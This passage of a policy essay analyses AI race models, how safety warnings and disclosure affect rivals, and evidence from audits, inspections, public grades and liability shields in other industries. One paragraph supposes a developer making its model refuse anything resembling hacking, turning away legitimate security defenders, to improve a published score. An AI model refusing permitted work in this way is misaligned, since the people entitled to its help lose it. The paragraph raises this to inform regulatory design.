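Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level, where e measures enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals or greater enmity, and more careful when µ is large, meaning that skill matters more than risk-taking.

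If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ at 2.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
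|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know capabilities, although when µ and e are both low, the risk can be smaller if teams know all capabilities than if each knows only its own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a related result. People chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. If capabilities were ranked publicly, every developer except the leader would know it was behind.

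The number of competitors matters in newer models too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Commitment devices can help in some cases, and a published framework that an outsider checks might serve as one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also slow firms down, because each may wait to learn from its rivals' experience.

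*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into impatience, the risk each firm imposes on others, and the contest for the lead. If customers favored developers with verified safety, this would mainly reduce the pressure from the contest for the lead. Liability would reduce the pressure from risk imposed on others, but only to the extent that a developer can pay damages.

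### Safety warnings and news about progress

Armstrong and colleagues' result concerns knowledge of capabilities, not safety practices. A developer that publishes how it protects its model's weights tells its rivals little about how their capabilities compare. But a report that a model can find serious software vulnerabilities reveals how capable the model is as well as the danger it poses. Disclosure laws require developers to disclose some information about both safety practices and capabilities.

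Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, shows that a safety warning can reveal information about a laboratory's capabilities even when it contains no capability figures. In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders fix the problem. A rival learns that rushing ahead is riskier than it thought, but it also infers that the laboratory is probably advanced, since advanced projects produce more dangerous findings. That inference may lead the rival to speed up. Its acceleration harms advanced laboratories most, so they report less often.

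In Ding's numerical example, the effect of allowing public warnings depends on how much outside reward a laboratory gets for issuing one.

| Outside reward | Rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when they are not rewarded, because a laboratory would accept the cost of reporting and a faster rival only if it expected the fix to prevent more harm than the race caused. Ding lists compliance safe harbors among the outside rewards that can make this result fail. A generous liability shield for public warnings could therefore make accidents more likely. Mandatory publication removes the rival's doubt about whether advanced laboratories are staying silent, and in this example the rival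 would speed up after every warning.

At a reward of 3.25, adding a confidential channel to defenders reduces the rival's response from 61% to 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large. This favours sending the most sensitive findings to a government office or a verifier. But customers and juries cannot reward what they never see, so secrecy also weakens the pressures meant to make rivals safer. The best compromise is probably to publish safety practices and audit results while keeping detailed findings about dangerous capabilities confidential.

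### When rivals can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race only once. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think developers may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which gives them more opportunity to cooperate. A developer is more likely to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too and if everyone gains from mutual caution. It also helps if the developer would lose little by being the only careful one, if cheating brings little advantage, and if everyone would be worse off if all developers raced.

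In the two-developer game, trust makes no difference if the developers play once. When s is 30, skipping earns an extra 15 whatever the rival does. If they instead play every year, and each stops being safe for good once it finds that the other skipped, skipping brings 45 for one year and 25 a year after that, compared with 30 a year for staying safe. A developer will then stay safe if it values next year's profit at 75% or more of this year's. If verifiers take two years to discover the cheating, that figure rises to 87%. Prompt verification can therefore support safety even if customers and courts ignore it.

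Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a continuous version of this problem. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They may tacitly agree to keep pace with safety research, each ready to race if it catches the other racing. Secret internal models make this harder because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices.

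Suppose that a firm's progress at maximum speed raises its own profit at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10%. Safety research advances at half the maximum speed, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant 5.5% annual risk of disaster, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can keep to the safe pace only if internal models stay hidden for no more than about a year. If the risk is below 5%, firms cannot keep to the safe pace however open they are. If the risk is 10% or more, they can do so even in secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time that models stay hidden.

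Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information on rivals' progress applies most strongly if one developer expects its next model to win the race outright. If developers expect to compete for years, knowing each other's progress can help them restrain one another. In both cases, knowing that a rival has kept its safety promises is less dangerous than knowing only that it is close behind.

### Developers outside the regime

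A disclosure regime might not cover every competitor. Foreign developers may be beyond a court's reach, and nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once a developer has released them. One objection to such a regime is therefore that developers outside it will take customers from those that comply, leaving the public no safer.

In the two-developer game, a covered developer will choose safety if s exceeds 45 − L, even against an uncovered rival that always skips it. But if s is 30 and the law simply forces the covered developer to be safe, it earns 10 instead of 25, while its unsafe rival serves 70% of the market. It would therefore pay up to 15 to move abroad. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete for them by weakening regulation.

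Relocation helps less if the law applies wherever a company sells its product, as the EU's product liability rules do. A developer outside the jurisdiction also has a reason to seek a certificate voluntarily if it wants customers who insist on one. The objection is strongest for developers with no assets in the country and for open-weight models, which people can use without buying anything from the developer.

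The closer an outsider is to the leader, the more it affects the leader's safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with e at 1, the leader takes full precautions if its lead is 1 but only half of them if its lead is 0.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most capable firm, so a firm racing from behind adds no risk until it catches up. A leader that holds back therefore still reduces the danger while its lead lasts. This applies only to disasters that require the most advanced model, and a model well behind the frontier might still be able to write the worm that hit the freight company.

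National rivalry could also increase enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It treats subordination to a rival and loss of control of superintelligent AI as separate harms, so a government that considers loss of control worse can find restraint in its own interest. A government that considers a rival's victory just as bad has much less reason to hold back, and is likely to see delay as the main drawback of disclosure rules. However, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running.

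## Experiments and natural experiments on disclosure and auditing in other industries

The models in the last two sections depend on quantities that have to be measured, such as how often auditors misreport and how much companies fear bad publicity. Economists have studied both in other industries. The best evidence comes from trials in which companies are chosen by lottery to face a new rule, because the two groups then differ only by chance. Natural experiments, in which a law happens to apply to some companies but not to similar ones, are easier to find, but their results are more likely to be misinterpreted.

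### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits the plant three times, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can ban firms that file false reports.

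*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factory owners all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

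The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly place about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

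The other plants stayed under the old rules. Near the end of the trial, engineers also checked a sample of these plants. For airborne particles, the usual auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention, while the engineers found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

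Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This suggests that most of the dishonesty came from how plants hired auditors. A state that licensed only well-qualified AI verifiers could have the same problem if developers were free to choose among them.

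About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

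This pattern arose because honest audits changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to punish what they revealed. When the regulator found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity less than 10% of the time. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the average fall. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300. They also warn that over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

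The trial cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and even with checks, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

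California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both forbid tying a verifier's fee to the result, but under both the developer still hires the verifier. A verifier may therefore still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke a verifier's licence would probably work more slowly than the engineers' visits in Gujarat, which usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.

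A government could copy the visits by having a second team rerun a random sample of a verifier's tests on the same version of the model. This would work well for test scores, but less well for judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because two competent verifiers could honestly disagree about that.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas Connecticut's pilot allows at most five IVOs, and some may be unable to test a given system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer would probably need a similarly long assignment.

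### Random workplace inspections

In California, workplace safety inspectors randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injury rates fell 9.4% further at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell 26% further. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment, or put firms out of business.

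Inspectors chose the firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the pool they were drawn from, so they had to pick a comparison group themselves. The study was therefore not a true randomised trial, so a Department of Labor review rates its causal evidence as "moderate".

The same researchers later studied a federal programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, that covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. This time they knew which workplaces were in the lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 3% figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth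 of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that inspections prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries each over five years, a 9% reduction. This figure may be larger partly because the paper adjusts for those later inspections. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. The FRONTIER Act instead scrutinizes most closely the companies with the most revenue and spending, which are likely to have the most capable models but are not necessarily the most careless.

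These inspections resemble the reformed audits in Gujarat because the firm neither chose nor paid the inspector. They show that such checks can reduce harm, though perhaps only modestly, without publicity.

### Publicity about violations

In 2009, OSHA adopted a policy of issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *'Regulation by Shaming'*). The threshold created a natural experiment because workplaces fined just above and just below $40,000 are probably much alike, apart from the publicity.

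Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure how a press release affected other workplaces. The sample was 150,000 inspections, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?* After a release, nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. At the lottery study's cost of $3,400 per inspection, those would have cost about $714,000.

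This is some of the best evidence that publicity about one company can change its rivals' behaviour. But the rivals seem to have acted to avoid trouble with their own workers rather than to win customers. The American Economic Association points out that press releases may be becoming less effective as unions and local newspapers decline. The method measures the effect of publicising fines of about $40,000, which may differ from the effect of publicising a much larger violation.

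The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so this only made investors more likely to notice them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) found that the requirement still had real effects.

According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study compared mines belonging to 151 owners with mines outside the rule. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, but the mines also became less productive. In an early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, disclosing that inspectors had found an imminent danger was associated with a 0.39% fall in the owner's market value, which would be $39 million for a company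 worth $10 billion.

The productivity loss suggests that the mines did become safer, since real precautions usually slow production. It also means mines not covered by the rule gained a cost advantage. Registered and unregistered owners may also differ in other ways, so some of the improvement could have come from another change that affected only the larger companies at about the same time.

Drinking water is a less obvious case for disclosure because most households cannot switch supplier. Since the 1990s, American water utilities have had to send customers annual reports on contaminants and rule violations. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project puts the fall in severe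 health violations at 40% to 57%, but adds that a 2011 federal review gave a less optimistic assessment of the reports.

One state may not be typical, so Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) studied the whole country in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They found no evidence that utilities reduced the violations customers would notice while neglecting others. The response also did not depend on customers' politics or demographics, so it is hard to say whose reaction the utilities feared.

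### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted similar schemes. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the hospital admissions finding was cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

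Ho and colleagues found that illness probably fell because a salmonella outbreak was ending when the grades began. The outbreak was one of the largest in California's history and had struck the south of the state in the preceding years, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. In 1998, salmonella cases fell by 41% in Orange County, which had no grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles.

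Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, where no such outbreak had occurred. Ho and colleagues reran Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found much the same "effect" there, even though none of those counties had changed its policy.

The original analysis used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, assuming that outside Los Angeles they followed the same trend as food poisoning. But food poisoning was falling there while the other illnesses were rising. With Southern California as the comparison, correcting for this changed the estimate from a fall of about 24% to a rise of about 2%, which was not statistically significant.

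In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still find a pronounced decline when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California, but they agree that it is insignificant when the comparison is with the rest of southern California. The southern comparison is more convincing because those counties went through the same outbreak. Ho and colleagues also tested whether grading in Los Angeles had improved restaurants in neighboring counties, which could have hidden a real effect, and found no sign that it had.

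They did not re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers, which may well be right. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a similar response in San Francisco, where posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get another. The Los Angeles grades may therefore have changed what restaurants and diners did without measurably affecting health.

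### How companies and inspectors game a published measure

Publishing a measure can also do harm. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how patients fared after heart bypass surgery. A surgeon can improve such a score by operating better, or by turning away the patients most likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler et al., 2003) used national data on elderly patients to see which happened.

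Dranove and colleagues found that report cards made surgeons and hospitals choosier about whom they treated. Patients were more likely to end up at a suitable hospital, but overall, care became more expensive and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The researchers conclude that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

An AI developer could respond to a score in a similar way. Suppose a regulator published how often each model agreed to help with hacking. A developer could improve its score by making its model refuse anything that looked like an attack, including requests from the security staff who defend the freight company's computers. Those staff would be worse off, like the sickest heart patients. A score that also counted wrongful refusals would reduce the incentive to do this.

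Inspectors can distort a measure too, even when they are independent of the businesses they inspect. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, it found inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. These inspectors were public employees whom the restaurants did not hire, so Gujarat's reforms would not have solved the whole problem.

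Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that when Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to post their grades online, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post than the weaker ones, although the unravelling argument predicts that the best restaurants will be the keenest to post. Bederson and colleagues think some of the better restaurants didn't post because they wanted to show that they had no need to advertise. If leading AI developers reasoned the same way, a voluntary certificate could attract mainly developers that feel they need to prove their safety.

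### How frontier AI compares

In the schemes that changed behaviour, people could understand what was measured, the outcomes were frequent enough to count, and someone could impose consequences for a bad result.

| Scheme | What it revealed | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Pollution readings against a legal limit | A regulator that could cut off the power |
| OSHA press releases | A large fine and the reason for it | Workers |
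| Mine-safety records | Citations and danger orders | Investors |
| Drinking-water reports | Contaminants and broken rules | Customers, perhaps through complaints |
| Restaurant grades | A letter in the window | Diners |
| State frontier AI laws | A framework in the developer's own words, and reports on models and incidents | State officials, customers, investors and staff |

Frontier AI disclosure does worst on simplicity, because each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. A pollution reading of twice the limit, by contrast, means the same at every plant. A customer who read two AI frameworks might still not know which company was safer, and the audits in Illinois will not show this, because they check each company only against its own promises. A common set of tests would allow a fairer comparison, but it would also give developers a narrower target,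 as the surgery report cards did for hospitals.

Catastrophes are too rare to use as an outcome measure, and even food poisoning was hard to study. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant hygiene grades in Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that hospital admissions fluctuated so much that a 20% improvement would be hard to detect.

Smaller incidents would be more frequent, but possibly still too rare to show whether a disclosure law works. Suppose the large developers together had five serious incidents a year, and a law reduced this to four. Annual counts vary so much by chance that a study would need about 35 years of records before the law and 35 after it to have a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them, so a careful developer could appear more dangerous than a careless one.

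Researchers could get a quicker answer by measuring precautions instead. For example, they could record how often outsiders break through a model's safeguards or how long a company takes to fix a reported flaw. These measurements are closer to the pollution readings in Gujarat because a second team can repeat them. They are useful only if the precautions prevent disasters, which the measurements cannot show.

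Several audiences could put pressure on AI developers, but how much is unclear. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be closer in severity to the utility cutoffs in Gujarat.

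Investors and staff may influence AI developers more than fines do. A fall in market value like the one mine owners suffered would be expensive for a large AI company, and developers compete for researchers who could leave after an embarrassing report. But the workers in Johnson's study were protecting themselves and could pressure their employer, whereas the freight company had no comparable way to pressure the developer before the worm struck.

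Most of these studies also measured how well companies obeyed existing rules. Utilities broke fewer water standards, workplaces committed fewer violations, and in Gujarat the plants near the legal limit hardly changed. These results support the idea that publicity and honest checks bring careless companies up towards a minimum, but give much less evidence about whether good companies will try to outdo one another. The state AI laws set almost no common minimum for safety, so disclosure has less to enforce than it had in these industries. The FRONTIER Act's proposed minimum requirements for frameworks could therefore matter as much as its audits.

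## Whether disclosure or certified compliance reduced lawsuits in other fields

The studies in the previous section measured whether disclosure and inspections made companies safer, but not whether the safer companies were sued less. Researchers have counted lawsuits against hospitals that admitted errors and companies that published bad news early. There is much less evidence on certification, although several American laws already give certified or compliant companies some protection in court.

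### Hospitals that admit their errors

Doctors often fear that admitting a mistake will lead to a lawsuit. The fear is reasonable, because an injured patient may not know that anyone made a mistake. The University of Michigan Health System took that risk in July 2001, when it began investigating malpractice claims itself. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. Otherwise, it explained why it had found no error and fought the claim. By 2003 it was also investigating injuries that its staff reported.

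*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
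| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Share of closed claims that the hospital paid | 50.5% | 42.8% |

Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. Most of the change came from lawsuits, since the rate of claims that never reached court did not fall significantly.

The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. The state had also capped some damages in 1994. Still, the hospital's claim rate was flat until 2001 and fell only after the programme began. Its costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below what its actuaries had predicted.

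The results are weaker evidence about patient safety, because the researchers did not measure injuries. Staff reported 15,650 incidents in the 2008 financial year, up from 2,660 in 2001, probably because they were more willing to report them. The hospital also paid fewer claims each year. Patients may have suffered fewer injuries or been satisfied with an apology, but Kachalia and colleagues could not rule out that the hospital failed to disclose some errors.

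Later evidence is more mixed. Medical Economics reports on a study of the Michigan programme in gastroenterology, where claims fell from 38 to 28, or from about 16 to 7 per 100,000 patient visits, but this evidence comes from the same health system. In a 2018 Health Affairs study, Kachalia and other researchers evaluated four Massachusetts hospitals against comparison hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability did not worsen at any of them.

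These hospitals offered compensation when they were at fault, and Kachalia and colleagues warn that disclosure alone might not have the same effect. A 2002 Pennsylvania law that required hospitals to tell patients about serious errors provides some evidence. According to *Breaking the Silence*, claims per 1,000 admissions did not change, and claims over disclosed errors settled for much more than others. The higher settlements may only mean that hospitals disclosed the worst injuries. But the unchanged claim rate suggests that the offer of money was an important part of Michigan's success. The AI disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish information, not to compensate anyone.

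### Whether early bad news invites shareholder suits

Shareholders often sue after bad news makes a company's share price fall, alleging that its managers knew earlier and misled them. Early disclosure could reduce the damages, because fewer people would buy shares at an inflated price. But it could also alert lawyers to a possible case.

Skinner's *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997) found some evidence that earlier disclosure led to smaller settlements, after allowing for the likely damages. It also found that companies made voluntary disclosures more often in quarters that led to litigation. This does not show that disclosure invites suits, because managers have the most reason to disclose early when the news is very bad, which is also when shareholders are most likely to sue.

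In *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?* (2005), Field, Lowry and Shu used a statistical method that accounts for how disclosure and litigation risk affect each other. They found no evidence that disclosure triggered lawsuits, and some evidence that it deterred certain kinds. According to Insurance Journal (2011), Dain Donelson and three colleagues matched 423 companies that shareholders had sued after disappointing earnings with 423 similar companies. Companies that revealed the bad news earlier were less likely to be sued.

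The results look worse for companies already facing a suit. *The Risks of Disclosure*, by Joshua Cutler, Angela Davis and Kyle Peterson (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), reports that companies were more likely to lose a motion to dismiss if they had issued more press releases and held more conference calls during the period at issue. Companies that lose this motion nearly always settle. The researchers found no such relationship in cases from before the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which requires plaintiffs to identify each misleading statement before they can obtain internal documents. Each extra statement therefore gives plaintiffs another chance to find one they can show was misleading without those documents.

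These findings are compatible because admitting a problem early can prevent a suit, while making many reassuring statements can help the plaintiffs once a suit begins. An AI developer that published a clear warning about a model's hacking ability would face different legal risks from one that issued ten announcements about its strong safeguards.

Lawsuits also affect how much companies disclose. Research has found that managers who have been sued tend to disclose less afterwards, and less precisely. Lowry, in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, considers this finding robust but questions how much the research shows about whether disclosure causes lawsuits. *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) warns that lawyers may use mandatory disclosures to bring weak but profitable cases instead of stronger ones, which could make litigation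 less effective at deterring misconduct.

The best evidence on how the threat of a suit affects disclosure comes from a 1999 ruling in which the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states made it harder for shareholders to sue. Class actions there fell by 50% more than elsewhere. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study by Joel Houston and colleagues, who compared 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies outside them. The two groups had issued about the same number of earnings forecasts before the ruling. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. The gap began to reverse after the Supreme Court set a more uniform standard in 2007.

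Fear of litigation therefore made these companies more open, because shareholders could sue over bad news that managers had withheld. This is a problem for any AI liability shield that does not require disclosure. Even a shield that does, such as the one in SB 3444, might discourage a developer from publishing anything beyond the required documents.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

The 1995 law also protects a company from private suits over a forecast if the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. Even without an adequate warning, plaintiffs must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. These protections do not cover statements about present facts.

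The legal protection for forward-looking statements appears to help companies defend against lawsuits. Cutler, Davis and Peterson found that companies that made more of these statements were less likely to lose the motion to dismiss, even though disclosure in general had the opposite effect. These companies may differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

Critics complain that companies earn the protection with boilerplate, long lists of standard warnings that tell investors little. In *Asher v. Baxter International*, a 2004 case about a medical products company, shareholders pointed out that the company's warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. The appeals court refused to dismiss the case before the shareholders had seen internal documents, because it could not tell whether the warnings left out what the company considered its main risks.

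Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found in a 2016 study that the complaint about boilerplate risk warnings is only partly justified. When the warnings were voluntary, companies at greater risk of litigation listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably than others. Some boilerplate therefore comes from companies that are less likely to be sued. But even when a list is long and up to date, a reader may not be able to tell which risk matters most. A court that accepted an AI developer's framework as a defence would face the same difficulty, and might need the developer's internal test results to resolve it.

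### Shields for approved products and compliant companies

Meeting an official standard does not necessarily reduce claims. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes an evaluation of risk management standards for British maternity services. Obstetrics and gynaecology's share of negligence claims fell from 28% in 1995–96 to 16% ten years later, but the evaluation found no evidence that the standards had directly affected the number, severity or type of claims. The standards gave no protection in court, so the evaluation did not test whether compliance reduces claims when it also provides legal protection.

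The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology in court. Congress passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that fear of ruinous lawsuits would not keep companies from selling it. If the Department of Homeland Security "designates" a product, the seller's liability for an attack is capped at the amount of insurance the department requires, and victims cannot claim punitive damages. A further review can lead to "certification", which creates a presumption that the seller is immune. Victims can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

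The Department of Homeland Security has approved hundreds of products and services under the SAFETY Act, so companies value its liability protection. There is little evidence of how the Act affects lawsuits, because the protection applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an act of terrorism occurred.

The best-known test of the SAFETY Act followed the 2017 shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel the gunman fired from, asked federal courts to declare that it was not liable because the concert's security company had a SAFETY Act certification. The Secretary of Homeland Security had not determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism. MGM and its insurers later agreed to pay the victims $800 million, and the litigation ended without a ruling on the Act.

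In 2018, Ohio passed a law covering a more common kind of harm, the theft of personal data by hackers. If victims sue a business for careless security, it has an affirmative defence provided that it followed a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Businesses can choose among several frameworks, including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and must keep up with revisions. No outside body has to certify the business, so it may still have to prove in court that it complied.

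Several other states have adopted versions of this law. Connecticut's version protects compliant companies only from punitive damages. In Utah, a company loses the defence if it knew of a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time.

No one has established whether these laws reduced data breaches or lawsuits. Comparing states would be difficult, because a large breach affects people in many states and their claims may not all fall under the law of the company's home state. A fall in lawsuits would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from better security or from victims with good claims giving up.

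Federal approval of medical devices is much clearer evidence that compliance can block claims. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after its most rigorous review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per application. The Supreme Court held that Riegel could not sue under state law for a defective design or inadequate warnings, because Congress had barred states from adding to the federal requirements. Patients may still sue a manufacturer that broke those requirements if state law imposes a matching duty.

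A federal judge soon relied on the decision, dismissing suits in 2009 over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, fracture-prone wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic nevertheless agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle claims over the leads. A company with a strong legal defence may therefore still pay a large settlement.

These cases do not show whether devices became less safe after 2008. A researcher could compare fully approved devices with devices that *Riegel* does not protect because they went through the FDA's shorter review. The comparison would be imperfect because the riskiest devices generally get the full review, and injury reports depend on how carefully hospitals look for problems.

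### Penalty relief for polluters that report themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find a violation, report it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy offers relief from government penalties, not private lawsuits, but it addresses the same fear that a company's own investigation will be used against it. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003 (Toffel and Short, 2007, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*). The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger.

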